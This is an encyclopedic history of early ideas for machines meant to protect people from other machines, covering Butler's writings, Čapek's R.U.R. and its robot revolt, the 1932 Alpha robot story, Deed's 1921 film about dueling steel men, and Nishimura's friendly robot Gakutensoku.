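# Early proposals to build protective machines against threats from machines

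## Early fears of machines and the ways people proposed to meet them

A protective machine is a machine proposed or built to reduce a danger from other machines. The idea dates back about a century, to a Czech play of 1920 in which a factory manager plans robots that will hate one another. Between 1986 and 2006, people designed automatic defences against self-copying machines, and people now make similar proposals for artificial intelligence (AI). The fear behind these proposals is older, and one of its earliest statements included the much simpler remedy of destroying the machines.

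### Butler's war on the machines

On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in the colony. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the new theory of evolution to tools. Butler argued that the vegetable kingdom had grown out of the mineral, that the animal had followed the vegetable, and that a mechanical kingdom was now growing too, from the lever up to the engines of the giant steamship Great Eastern. In his account, people did the selecting in this kingdom by keeping and improving whatever served them, and they worked much faster than nature. Each improvement gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to be to them what intellect is to people.

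Butler predicted that machines would keep people alive, much as people keep horses and dogs, because the machines would still need someone to fuel, repair and breed them. He thought people would be fed and looked after, and probably more comfortable than before. His remedy was "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, and he argued that if anyone objected that such a war was impossible, the objection would prove that it was already too late. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, since a footnote treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, but people's dependence on a thing is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to abolish it.

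Butler worked out the consequences of destroying machines in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed its newer ones. He recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Centuries before the traveller arrives, a professor has persuaded the Erewhonians that machines will supplant them. He fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants to stop the process while people still can. He also sees that people would not survive destroying every machine, since without tools, clothing and machine-made food they would die out within six weeks. After haggling, the Erewhonians destroy all machinery that has been in use for 271 years or less.

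In Butler's story, machines are abolished only after a long civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", which is said locally to have halved the population. The anti-machinists need advanced weapons to win, so they use every known improvement in the art of war and invent new weapons of their own. Afterwards they burn the workshops and the treatises, but they cannot destroy the knowledge completely. Some three centuries later, scholars work out from surviving fragments what the lost machines were for.

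### R.U.R. and the robot revolt

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. He wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague in early 1921 and in New York in 1922, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In a 1933 newspaper account, included in *Inventing Roboti* (Čapek and Čapek, 2022), Karel said that his brother Josef, a painter and writer, had suggested the word. *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* (Jordan) traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. The play's robots look like people and are made from an artificial living substance, with no metal parts.

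In the English stage version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a factory on a remote island makes artificial workers who are strong, clever and cheap, at 150 dollars each, and who want nothing. Helena Glory comes to liberate them but instead marries the general manager, Harry Domin. Over the next ten years, workmen in America smash robots, people arm the robots against the workmen, governments buy robots as soldiers, and women stop having children. Meanwhile, Helena persuades the factory's physiologist, Dr Gall, to make a few hundred robots more like people, hoping they will understand people better. The robots organise, declare man an outlaw and order one another to kill all humans. The managers hide the revolt from Helena, who wants the factory closed because children are no longer being born. She burns both copies of the formula for making robots, the only thing the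 managers could have bargained with. The robots spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They then find that they cannot make more robots. At the end, a male and a female robot fall in love, and life looks set to begin again.

The men in the besieged house argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his own alterations. The business manager, Busman, points out that there is only one altered robot to every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he says was set by demand and not by the factory. Čapek leaves the question open. He told a London paper that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands", and complained that critics had paid too much attention to the robots, when he "was much more interested in men". But the revolt had the lasting influence, and Jordan finds it in the Terminator, the computer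 HAL 9000 and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*.

### The fear reaches the newspapers

In 1932 American newspapers reported that a robot named Alpha had shot its inventor, Harry May. May showed the steel-clad figure to paying crowds in Britain, where it seemed to stand, talk and fire a pistol on spoken command. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the popular version, in which Alpha stood up unprompted before an audience in Brighton, ignored May's shouts, took a step forward and shot him through the hand. May supposedly remarked that he had always felt Alpha would turn on him some day. On 27 September a Louisiana newspaper, the Ruston Daily Leader, ran an editorial, reprinted in Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)*, that treated the event as *Frankenstein* come true. "A robot has shot its master," its writer declared, adding that steel monsters now gave people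 the cold chills that ghosts had given their fathers.

The accident was probably less dramatic than most newspapers made it. According to *Shot by Robot* (1932), a short report in New Zealand's King Country Chronicle, May was loading a blank cartridge with his hand near a hole cut in the barrel to let the gas escape. The gun went off and severely burned his hand. Alpha was delivering its usual line for that part of the act, a warning that it would blow his hand off. May could only suggest that something said in the audience had affected the mechanism. He promised to carry on with the show, because otherwise it would look as if Alpha "had become my master". Gizmodo found only one newspaper that had printed this less dramatic version.

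The story that Alpha walked and fired a gun is also hard to reconcile with the machine itself. When Alpha was at Macy's department store in New York in 1934, the reporter for Time's *Science* pages saw that its feet were bolted to the floor and that wires ran from it to large control cabinets behind a curtain. By then, the injury in the story had also become more serious. In the Time article, the pistol takes the skin off May's arm from wrist to elbow. *Alpha* (2013), a page on a website about the history of robots, reproduces the article's full text.

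According to that page, Alpha probably did not respond to speech at all. May claimed that its circuits recognised the pattern of rising and falling pitch in set phrases. In a newsreel film, however, Alpha answers casual speech, which equipment of that kind could hardly have handled. The page concludes that a hidden assistant switched the motors and supplied the voice. This inference from film and photographs is persuasive. If it is right, the robot made no decision to shoot, and the incident was only a gun going off too close to a man's hand.

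Fear of automation gave readers a reason to believe wilder stories about machines. By the end of the Great Depression, about a quarter of jobless Americans thought they had lost their jobs to automation, according to a Virginia Postrel book cited by Gizmodo. In October 1937 the American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published "A Whole World of Metal Men", an unsigned article that attributed its forecast to a forgotten book by a German scientist named Professor von Schmidt. Steve Carper, who describes the article in Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?*, could find no trace of the professor, so the article is evidence of little beyond what editors thought would sell.

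The forecast describes a factory in which worker-robots push buttons and run elevators, "secretary-robots" give them orders, a "robot-de-luxe" watches production, and a "dictator-robot" resembling a giant telephone exchange controls them all. The robots eventually come to regard people as inferior savages and confine them to reservations and escape-proof islands until the race dies out. The robots then rust away because the secret of making them died with the last man, an ending very close to Čapek's. A passage quoted in Gizmodo's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* places the turning point at the moment when robots can control each other without human help. Machines that supervise other machines are thus part of the danger in this forecast, although later proposals would offer them as protection.

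### Four fears and four responses

These stories run together several fears that call for different remedies:

- Revolt. The machine has purposes of its own and turns on people, as the robots do in *R.U.R.*
- Replacement. The machine need not attack anyone. People lose their work, their authority or their reason to have children. Butler's letter is about this, and so is half of *R.U.R.*, where one robot does the work of two and a half men.
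- Accident. The machine has no purposes and does damage through a fault. Alpha's pistol belongs here, and so does the occasion when, by May's account, its arm came down unexpectedly and put an assistant in hospital.
- Misuse by an owner. The machine does exactly as its owner orders, and the order is the danger. In *R.U.R.* robot soldiers kill more than seven hundred thousand citizens of an occupied territory, evidently on their commander's instructions.

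It can be hard to tell a malfunction from a revolt. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The factory's managers call this "Robot's Cramp" and treat it as a breakdown, but Helena thinks it is a kind of revolt. Better engineering would be the answer to a breakdown, but if Helena is right, it would make the robots more capable of rebelling.

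People have responded in four ways. The oldest is to forbid or destroy the machines. Butler had already identified the main objection, that people come to need them. *R.U.R.* adds a political objection: the universities petition for a limit on production, but shareholders want dividends, governments want soldiers and manufacturers want cheap labour. When Helena asks whether anybody has demanded a complete stop, Gall replies that people would stone anyone who did to death.

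A milder course is to keep the machines but have a way to shut them down. The island has two. Under a strict order, any robot that suffers an attack of the cramp is ground up in the stamping mill. Helena gets an exception for Radius, a robot she likes, and he later leads the attack on the house. The second safeguard is control of the formula for making robots. Robots wear out in about twenty years, so whoever holds the formula can let them die out by making no more. Gall says that with such a trump card he never feared the robots would win. But twenty years is a long time to wait when the robots are already at the railings, and by then Helena has burned the formula. In both cases, human decisions rather than faults in the mechanism undo the safeguard.

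Others have tried to make the machine itself safe. Gall gives his robots nerves for pain, but only so that they will stop damaging themselves, which protects the company's property rather than people. Helena makes a real attempt at safety with her plan to make the robots more human, but Gall, at least, believes it caused the revolt. The professor in *Erewhon* had already rejected this approach because he doubted that anyone could ever safely rely on a machine's moral sense. The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov later gave the approach its most famous form in his Three Laws of Robotics.

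The remaining response is to build a protective machine. It appeals most when the other three look hopeless because people will not give the dangerous machines up, cannot count on switching them off in time, and do not trust the manufacturer to have made them safe. Some protective machines work by example or authority, while others, called counter-machines, attack, disable or remove the dangerous machine. The electrified railing in *R.U.R.* is a crude counter-machine, if a fence counts as a machine. The engineers run up to 1,200 volts from the power station through the garden railing, and the current kills five robots. It also kills Busman, who has gone out to buy the robots off with half a billion in notes and cheques. The robots then capture the power station, and the railing goes dead. Domin had also ordered a gunboat six months earlier as a precaution, but the robots board it and train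 its guns on the house.

The definition depends on the source of the danger, so it excludes some machines that seem to qualify. In May 1924 the American publisher Hugo Gernsback described a "Radio Police Automaton" in his magazine *Science and Invention*. It would be a bulletproof mechanical figure with a petrol engine, gyroscopes to keep it upright and caterpillar treads on its feet. Officers in a car behind would steer a regiment of them by radio. Each would carry a tank of tear gas, a loudspeaker for shouting orders and, in place of police clubs, spinning discs that swung lead balls on flexible leads. Gernsback recommended it for dispersing mobs, for war and even for industry. He wanted to reduce the danger from crowds and mentioned no hostile machine, so the Automaton is neither a protective machine nor a counter-machine, even if he thought it would protect the public. For people in the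 crowd, it would be an example of the fourth fear. The same hardware would qualify if he had meant it for use against other people's automata.

### Four kinds of evidence

Ideas for protective machines have appeared in fiction, exhibited machines, working programs and engineering proposals, which provide different kinds of evidence. A play or story shows that somebody had thought of a danger or remedy by a certain date. Its author may also work out consequences that an engineer would miss, such as the man who dies on his own side's fence. But fiction cannot show that a remedy works, because the author decides whether it does.

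Spectators saw exhibited machines move, but that doesn't establish what moved them. Alpha shows how much the actual mechanism can differ from what the audience sees when the exhibitor is also a showman. A working program leaves less room for doubt because it ran on real computers and other people could examine its code or the damage. Its mistakes count as evidence as much as its successes do. Still, the result holds only for the computers and opponents it actually encountered.

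Engineering proposals describe an unbuilt mechanism in enough detail for others to criticise it, and they vary widely in quality. Gernsback specified an engine of twenty to forty horsepower for his Automaton and assured readers that anyone could construct it with the means then available, but it was never built, as Gizmodo's *Hugo Gernsback's Robocops of 1924* notes. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) is much more careful. It reprints design guidelines under which a self-copying device would depend on an artificial "vitamin" found nowhere in nature, or on a broadcast signal, or would carry a termination date. The vitamin is similar to Domin's hold over the formula, except that an engineer can use chemistry to investigate what would happen if the device became able to work without it.

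Freitas and Merkle cite writers from every decade since the 1910s who feared that self-replicating machines would get out of control, listing novelists and scientists together. They illustrate a runaway factory with Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which an automatic factory network keeps consuming the planet's minerals after a war because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over.

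## Machines meant to fight or hate other machines, 1920 to 1921

Characters in two stories from the start of the 1920s build, or plan to build, machines that will oppose other machines. In *L'uomo meccanico* ("The Mechanical Man"), an Italian film of 1921 by André Deed, a professor builds a steel man to stop another steel man that a criminal gang controls. In the play *R.U.R.*, the general manager Domin plans to manufacture robots that will hate one another too much to rebel together. The play is slightly older than the film, but Deed probably did not take the idea from it. In his notes on the film for Il Cinema Ritrovato, a festival of restored films in Bologna, Michele Canosa calls a link improbable and traces the steel man to the older tradition of automata.

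### The stolen steel man and its rival

Deed, a French comic actor who had become famous in Italy, wrote and directed the film and played its clown, Saltarello. He planned it as the middle part of a three-part serial about an adventuress called Mado. The first part is lost, and he either abandoned the third or never began it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Mechanical Man, The*, the middle part was also thought lost until pieces of the Portuguese version turned up in Brazil. About 26 minutes survive. The censor's certificate gives the original length as 1,821 metres. Estimates of what remains range from a little over a third, in Jean Gili's notes for Il Cinema Ritrovato, to about 40 per cent, in Kage Baker's *Ancient Rockets* (2009), or roughly 600 to 740 metres. Censors had already shortened the film before parts of it were lost. Gili reconstructed the plot from an early draft of the screenplay,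 so part of the story below comes from that draft rather than the surviving footage.

A scientist designs a remote-controlled robot, and Mado's gang sees that it would be useful for robbery. The scientist dies, but the police arrest the gang before it can get the blueprints. Mado escapes, tricks the scientist's niece, Elena D'Ara, into handing over the plans, has the robot built and uses it to commit a series of crimes.

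In the draft screenplay, radio waves drive an electric mechanism inside the steel man's body. An operator in a laboratory makes all its decisions and controls it with a row of handles, which can give it enormous strength and speed at any distance. The operator can also electrify its body if someone tries to seize it. In the film, the operator also has a screen that shows what is happening around the machine, though television was still experimental at the time.

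The robot seems to have a cutting torch in its arms, and it can change gear and almost catch a fleeing car. Baker noticed that the car tows the robot on a trailer for part of this chase, behind smoke and fireworks. At a fancy-dress ball, the guests take the robot for a man in costume until it starts to misbehave.

Professor D'Ara, the dead scientist's brother, then builds another mechanical man, and the two machines fight in an opera house. According to SF Encyclopedia, this is probably the first robot fight on film, and a slightly disappointing one. The fight is inconclusive. Elena's boyfriend, Saltarello, creeps into Mado's control room and short-circuits the equipment, which electrocutes Mado and blows up her robot.

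### The problem of equal opponents

Plot summaries do not make clear whether the professor copied his brother's design or made a new one. If he copied it, his machine would have only an even chance of winning a fight to the finish, and its chance of surviving would fall with each new attacker. Mado has the plans and can build more. A defending machine that had to beat three equal attackers in a row would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving, even if it came out of each fight undamaged. The professor could also build more machines, but then the side with more money for steel would win, and Mado can get money by using a robot to rob people.

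The professor also acts late, because he has no reason to build his machine until Mado's is already loose. His machine can't help anyone she robs before it is finished, and even then she chooses where to strike next and he has to follow. Building the defender in advance would have brought a different risk, because Mado could have stolen it instead of making her own.

The more serious problem is that the professor's machine fights the wrong opponent. Mado's robot has no purposes of its own, so the danger is misuse by an owner, and the robot is only the visible part of that danger. If the professor's machine wins, Mado is still free and still has the plans. Saltarello stops both Mado and the robot at once by reaching the control room, without using a robot himself. The professor's own laboratory would be just as vulnerable to anyone who found the way in. Elena could have prevented the threat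 most easily by keeping the blueprints to herself.

In the professor's favor, a machine of equal strength might at least keep the other one busy until someone found the control room, and a robot that needed no operator would have no control room to attack. Deed was also a comic star directing himself as Saltarello, so he had good reasons to give Saltarello the winning move whether or not it was sound engineering. The film shows that somebody in 1921 had noticed the weak point of remote control, but not how often anyone would manage to exploit it.

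### Domin's plan for national robots

The robots in *R.U.R.* have no operator for a Saltarello to surprise. They have begun to organise themselves, and Domin plans to undermine the ties between them.

Just before he announces it, the managers believe they have survived a revolution. The last ship to reach the island brought a newspaper report that robots at Le Havre had founded an organisation and appealed to robots everywhere, and no ship or telegram has arrived since. When the regular mail boat appears exactly on time, they take this as proof that people have won. Helena begs them to close the factory anyway. Domin answers that they are about to expand it because of the revolt.

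Domin plans for the company to stop making a single universal robot on a single island and open a factory in every country. Each factory will give its robots a distinct colour and language, so that robots from different factories will be strangers and unable to understand one another. People will then encourage them to hate any robot with a different factory mark. In the 1923 stage version of Čapek's play, Domin concludes, "So humanity will be safe."

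That sentence is missing from the Czech text at Project Gutenberg and from David Wyllie's later translation of *R.U.R.* (Čapek, 1921). The versions also differ on the source of the robots' hatred. In the English stage version, it grows out of misunderstanding, and people only "egg them on a little". In the Czech, people are to teach the robots to hate, with the language barrier as an aid, and each robot is to hate the others to the death, to the grave and for ever.

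The English stage version also softens the politics. In the Czech original, a drunken Hallemeier, the head of robot psychology, welcomes the plan and lists the robots they will make: black, Swedish, Italian and Chinese. He dares anyone to try knocking "organisation" and "brotherhood" into their heads after that. On the English stage the list changes to "Negro", Swedish and Czechoslovakian robots, and he breaks off before he gets to brotherhood. Czech audiences heard that the plan was meant to keep robots from uniting, but an English audience could take it for a precaution against war between robots and people.

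Domin wants all this in order to gain time. In the Czech he asks to keep mankind *u vesla* ("at the oar"), an idiom for being in power, for just another hundred years, no matter what it takes. Wyllie translates this as mankind with its "nose to the grindstone", which is nearly the opposite of what Domin wants, since he dreams of freeing everyone from work. In the stage version, Domin predicts that mankind can keep things going for a century at most. In the Czech, then, national robots are a way to hold on to power while people grow into something better. Domin never explains what will happen to the robots' everlasting hatred when the century is over.

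Helena calls the plan "dreadful" in the English stage version, "horrible" in Wyllie's translation and *ohavné* (vile or abominable) in Czech. She objects to doing such a thing at all, not to its chances of success, and immediately asks Domin again to close the factory before it is too late. It is already too late, and nobody ever builds a national robot. The engineer Fabry comes in from the harbour with a leaflet ordering robots to kill mankind. The mail boat has arrived on time, evidently with a robot crew, carrying nothing but bales of these leaflets.

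Once the robots have surrounded the house, Dr Gall looks out of the window and tells Domin that they made a serious mistake by making the robots' faces too much alike. Domin begins to ask whether things would have gone differently if each face had been different, but Gall means only that the sight would have been less awful. A hundred thousand identical faces are staring up at him, and he compares them to expressionless bubbles. His remark might sound like late support for the national robots, but he never suggests that robots with different faces would not have revolted.

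### Would hatred have kept people safe?

The plan assumes that a revolt needs coordination, that coordination needs a common language, and that people can choose whom the robots hate. The play contains enough detail to test each assumption.

Coordination helps the robots. They seize the telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships along with the firearms, and a factory whistle signals the attack on the house. But they would not need every robot in the world to win. In the stage version, Hallemeier estimates that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and that a hundredth of them would be enough to finish mankind off. Shortly afterwards he drinks to "the hundred new factories". If a hundred factories shared the output equally, the robots of any one nationality would be exactly that hundredth. They would share a colour, a language and a factory mark, and nothing in Domin's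 plan would stop them from uniting with each other.

Domin's best answer would be that the other ninety-nine nationalities would attack the rebels. The national robots would then act as counter-machines, with far better odds than the professor has in Deed's film. But robots that attack Swedish robots for being Swedish are not defending people. They would attack just as readily if the Swedish robots were only sweeping the streets, and a war between robot nations would take place in cities where people live.

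The premise about language is the weakest. In Wyllie's translation, the first robot Helena meets is Sulla, a typist who can at least begin a business letter in four languages. Domin boasts that a robot can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word after hearing it read. Robots with memories like that would learn one another's languages faster than people do, and a single interpreter could translate a leaflet for a whole country. The company could make robots that can't learn languages, but it would lose the customers who want clerks and sailors.

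One able organiser may have been enough to start the revolt. In the Czech original and Wyllie's translation, Gall mentions that Damon, the best of his altered robots, was sold to Le Havre, where the first robot organisation appears. Čapek leaves the audience to make the connection. English audiences could not make it because the 1923 translation cut Damon and gave some of his lines to the robot leader Radius (Kinyon, 1999, *The Phenomenology of Robots*).

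An ordinary robot hates nobody. When Domin asks the robot Marius in the opening scene whether he would take Sulla to be cut open, Marius agrees at once and explains that he does not understand pity. Domin can therefore already turn one robot against another with a simple order. He needs hatred only because he can no longer count on obedience, and robots that hate would have to feel strongly about something. Gall blames the revolt on the greater irritability of the robots he altered, so Domin would be building the suspected fault into every new robot and relying on upbringing to direct it safely.

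Domin himself gives a reason to doubt that upbringing could do this. When Helena confesses that she asked for more human robots, he tells her that nobody can hate man more than man. The national robots would be more human in this respect. They would also take orders from people every day, while the foreign robots they were supposed to hate would mostly be far away.

The plan also undermines the managers' other safeguard, their control of the formula. Factories in every country would presumably need the formula too, or at least the two secret ingredients on which a robot's life depends. Burning the copies on the island would then not have stopped the robots from making more of themselves, because they would probably have found what they needed in one of the hundred factories.

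Domin has noticed a real danger, though. When every robot comes from one factory and follows one design, anything that turns one against people may turn them all. Real differences in how robots were built might reduce this danger, and people now debate similar questions about rivalry among AI systems. But Domin changes only the colour, hair and language, so his robots would be equal opponents, like Deed's two steel men. Equality is no use to the professor, who needs his machine to win. Domin would be content with a stalemate, which equal robots might well provide, but it would have to last a hundred years without a truce.

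### Strike-breaking, nationalism and colonial rule

Audiences in the 1920s readily recognised robots as workers. The labour historian Tobias Higbie argues in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) that people connected the revolt on stage with the strikes and revolutions then happening around the world. He borrows the language of trade unions when he describes Domin's aim as undoing "the solidarity of the Robots". Supporters of labour usually identified with the robots to some degree, while mainstream reviewers sided with the human characters. Domin's plan would therefore have looked like union-busting to many supporters of labour, and like a sensible precaution to others in the audience.

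Domin's plan to turn robots against one another closely resembles strike-breaking. Employers had often replaced strikers with workers of another nationality or race, who might not share the strikers' language or grievances. In the play, robots first fill this role against human workmen. In the stage version, a newspaper also reports that robot infantry fired on the crowd during a rebellion in Madrid, killing and wounding nine thousand people.

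Domin has fewer alternatives than a human employer. According to Higbie, companies of the period met unrest with repression, but also with savings schemes, shares in the firm and committees to represent employees. The company built its robots to want nothing, so none of these benefits would interest them when they refuse to work. Apart from force and the formula, Domin has little left to try except dividing the robots.

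National feeling usually draws on a shared past, but Hallemeier tells Helena in the opening scene that robots have no history, so Domin would have to build all of it into them. The satire is probably directed at people who produce national hatred because they have a use for it, as Domin plans to do in factories, rather than at nations as such. Čapek had written for Czech nationalist groups before he was twenty, and one biographer whom Higbie cites emphasises his defence of the new Czechoslovak state as well as his distrust of communism and fascism.

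Rule on the island also resembles colonial rule. A small group governs a much larger population, depends on its work and stays in power by keeping its subjects divided. Colonial governments similarly recruited soldiers from one people to police another. Hallemeier's list, which puts black robots next to three nationalities, mixes race and nation as a colonial administrator might have done. The robots' manifesto also supports the comparison in the Czech text that Kinyon quotes, which attributes it to their first "racial organization". The Czech text at Project Gutenberg has only "first organization", and the English stage version has "first International organization". If the robots think of themselves as one race under foreign masters, Domin's plan is to divide that race into nations before it can act.

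Kinyon reads the play through the German philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave's work and the slave becomes the stronger. Domin's plan would not reduce that dependence, since people would need the national robots as much as they needed the universal ones. Kinyon also argues that Radius wants power for himself and uses the common cause as a cover. If that is right, separating the robots would not remove such ambitions. A national robot with Radius's character would start with more than Radius did, because it would have followers who spoke its language and an enemy to warn them about.

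### The fighting machine after 1921

Later writers used Deed's duel far more than Domin's factories. Higbie finds that work, if it appears at all, has become a background detail in modern robot stories, which more often feature shootouts between good humans and bad machines.

The Japanese comic *Tetsujin 28-gō* ("Iron Man No. 28"), which Mitsuteru Yokoyama began in July 1956, closely resembles *L'uomo meccanico*. In the story, the Imperial Japanese Army develops giant robots late in the Second World War and hides them after the surrender for fear of what they could do in the wrong hands. The remote control for the twenty-eighth passes to Shotaro Kaneda, a ten-year-old detective whose father helped to build it. He uses the robot to fight criminals and equally powerful robots, including Black Ox, built by a reclusive scientist called Franken. People often credit the series with the first giant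 humanoid robot controlled from outside by an operator, although Deed's appeared 35 years earlier.

Yokoyama drew on the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*, which had persuaded him that the monster is neither good nor evil. This is literally true of his robot, which obeys whoever holds the remote control. Yokoyama guards against misuse by giving the control to a trustworthy boy who is friends with the chief of police. In a 1992 television sequel, Shotaro's son has to point a control gun at the robot before it will take a command, so he must be at the fight, where an enemy can see him. Mado could sit in a distant room and watch on a screen.

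The Mexican director Guillermo del Toro has named *Tetsujin 28-gō* as an influence on his 2013 film *Pacific Rim*, in which people control giant robots to fight giant alien monsters. Because the monsters are not machines, these robots are not protective machines in the sense used here.

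## Gakutensoku, a friendly robot built in answer to R.U.R.

Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biologist, thought the mistake in *R.U.R.* was making robots slaves, so he built a robot for people to admire instead of one that would fight other robots. Gakutensoku, which he first exhibited in Kyoto in 1928, was a huge seated figure that closed its eyes, seemed to think, smiled and moved a pen. He designed it as a benevolent alternative to the robots people feared. It was probably the first robot built in East Asia. Unlike Deed's steel men and Domin's national robots, which were fictional, Gakutensoku was a real machine, and Nishimura published an account of how it worked.

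### A biologist's objection to robot slaves

Nishimura was born in 1883, studied at Columbia University in New York during the First World War and became a professor at Hokkaido Imperial University in northern Japan. He worked on marimo, a green alga that forms balls in lakes. He had his house built around a tree growing on his land so that he would not have to cut it down.

Schnapp, in *Let Robots Be Robots*, a talk written in 2019, places Nishimura at the Tokyo premiere of Čapek's play in 1923 and reports that it moved and dismayed him. Nishimura lived far from Tokyo, however, and Schnapp cites no evidence that he attended. Frumer (2020), in *The short, strange life of the first friendly robot*, also implies a 1923 premiere in Tokyo, dating the Prague premiere two years earlier. But the Tsukiji Little Theatre, which put on the best-known early Japanese production, only opened in 1924. There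 may have been more than one staging. *1928 – "Gakutensoku" Pneumatic Writing Robot*, a page on a website about old robots, reports at least two performances in Japan by the time Nishimura made his machine. Either year leaves him time to think about the play before he started building.

Jordan points out that the Slavic root of "robot" means "slave", and Nishimura objected to this meaning. In Schnapp's account, he thought Čapek had correctly identified what was wrong with industrial society but had not found a solution. If a robot is a mirror of humanity, then designing it as an unfeeling beast of burden puts humanity in the same position. Nishimura instead wanted a friend and collaborator capable of affection, growth and even wisdom.

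That is Schnapp's paraphrase, but one sentence survives in translation from an essay Nishimura wrote for a magazine, the Sunday Mainichi, in November 1928. *Nishimura, Busa and ?* (McCarty, 2023) takes it from a 2006 book on Japanese robots by Timothy Hornyak. If humans are the children of nature, Nishimura wrote, "artificial humans created by the hand of man are thus nature's grandchildren." Butler had also put machines into nature's family tree, but he expected them to supplant their makers, whereas Nishimura's sentence suggests that people owe them some care. Kinship doesn't guarantee good treatment, however, since people have often treated nature badly.

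In 1926 Nishimura resigned from the university and moved to Osaka, where he wrote editorials for the Osaka Mainichi newspaper and began building the robot with a few assistants. It is unclear whether he moved for the robot or for the job.

Meanwhile, the American company Westinghouse was publicising Televox, a remote-control device with a decorative face and limbs. It could more or less answer the telephone and communicated in buzzes. Many earlier mechanical men had been frauds, but Schnapp thinks Nishimura was bothered more by the lack of social purpose in the race to build mechanical servants.

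### A drum, rubber tubes and compressed air

The most detailed technical account is *学天則の意匠と動作* ("The Design and Movements of Gakutensoku") by Hasegawa (長谷川, 2008), a curator at the Osaka Science Museum. He was preparing a replica and worked from Nishimura's writings, newspapers of the time and a handful of photographs. Nishimura had given the robot's height as eight shaku, about 2.4 metres, "from the waist up", but it apparently had no lower half, so it is unclear where he started measuring. Hasegawa used two men standing beside it in one photograph for scale and estimated that it was about 3.2 metres from the floor to the top of the head. The desk in front of it was also about 3.2 metres wide.

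An electric compressor sent air through rubber tubes to the moving parts. A rotating shaft with many wart-like bumps controlled the flow. As the shaft turned, each bump pressed a particular tube shut for a set time, then moved on and let the air through again. The arrangement of the bumps therefore determined which part moved, when and for how long, much as the pins on a music box's cylinder determine the tune. The mechanism could not respond to the audience, and changing the performance would have required changing the bumps.

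Nishimura used air to move Gakutensoku, although he could have used motors. His newspaper's staff bulletin gave practical reasons: air moved the parts smoothly and quietly, and flexible tubes made it easier to fit a changing expression into a head that also turned from side to side. Satō, in *Japan's First Robot*, adds that Nishimura wanted the movements to look human, with the tubes as blood vessels and the flow of air as breath. Both sets of reasons suited a friendly robot, since a noisy giant would have seemed less friendly.

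No film of Gakutensoku survives, so Hasegawa compared photographs to work out how it moved. The upper and lower eyelids opened by about the same amount, whereas in people the upper lid moves much more. He suspects that Nishimura wanted the half-open eyes to look absorbed in creation rather than sleepy. When Hasegawa switched between two aligned photographs, he saw that the body sat slightly further back in one, probably because the chest was "breathing". Nishimura listed the fingers among the moving parts, but the hands look the same in every picture. An odd crack in the left hand may come from a mechanism that Nishimura tried to install.

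A performance began when a mechanical bird perched above Gakutensoku cried. The bird was called Kokukyōchō, which means "bird informing dawn". Gakutensoku closed its eyes and looked thoughtful. Then it opened its eyes, a lamp in its left hand lit up to show inspiration, and it smiled and began to move the pen in its right hand.

Sources disagree about whether anything appeared on the paper. Satō describes written messages, and *1928* specifies Chinese characters. Hasegawa concludes that the robot only mimed writing, with a forearm that swung from side to side and perhaps twisted a little. He is probably right, because writing legible characters requires moving a pen accurately in two directions and lifting it between strokes, which would be hard to do with air and rubber tubes. As with Alpha, people credited the machine with more than it could do. Schnapp wonders whether Gakutensoku was partly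 a fake, like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machines that hid a human player. He offers no evidence, and the published mechanism could plausibly have produced everything in the photographs.

### What the face and carvings meant

The name Gakutensoku means "learning from the laws of nature", although Schnapp prefers "laws of heaven". Nishimura explained much of the symbolism in a 1930 book. He gave the robot what he considered the best features of all the world's peoples, so that it would favour no race and belong to no particular period or set of customs. The cosmos flower on its chest stood for the universe. The robot wore a crown of green leaves because leaves make food from soil and sunlight and so feed other living things.

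The pen was shaped like a *kabura-ya*, an arrow that Japanese armies shot towards the enemy to announce the start of a battle. Nishimura took only the idea of a beginning from the arrow, and used it as a symbol of human creativity. The lamp imitated a cluster of crystals. Nishimura wrote in 1931 that it had more than fifty six-sided points, but Hasegawa counted only about thirty in the photographs, and they look like plain cones. Nishimura may therefore have exaggerated a little when he described his machine.

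The carvings on the desk come closest to an argument about conflict. In the middle was the sun with the three-legged crow that lives there in legend. Around it were a frog, a snake, a pheasant and a centipede, which are one another's enemies. Nishimura used them to show that nothing in the living world is unnecessary, including a creature's enemies. The enmity he depicted already existed in nature, unlike the enmity Domin planned to create among robots.

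The signs for male and female were on either side of the desk, with flames beside the female sign and a stream beside the male one. A fruitful tropical tree and a kind of oak were below them. According to legend, people planted this kind of oak after a war as a prayer for peace.

By 1931 Nishimura had rebuilt the robot five times since Kyoto, with new clothes and a new rubber face. In early photographs the female sign on the desk is upside down, and in later ones he has corrected it.

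### From Kyoto to an unknown end

Gakutensoku debuted in September 1928 at an exposition in Kyoto commemorating the coronation of Emperor Hirohito. In 1929 it went to Tokyo, Osaka and Hiroshima, to the Chosun Exhibition in Korea, and to China. It was still in use in 1931, when Nishimura was photographed with it and published an article about how it worked, but it disappeared after that.

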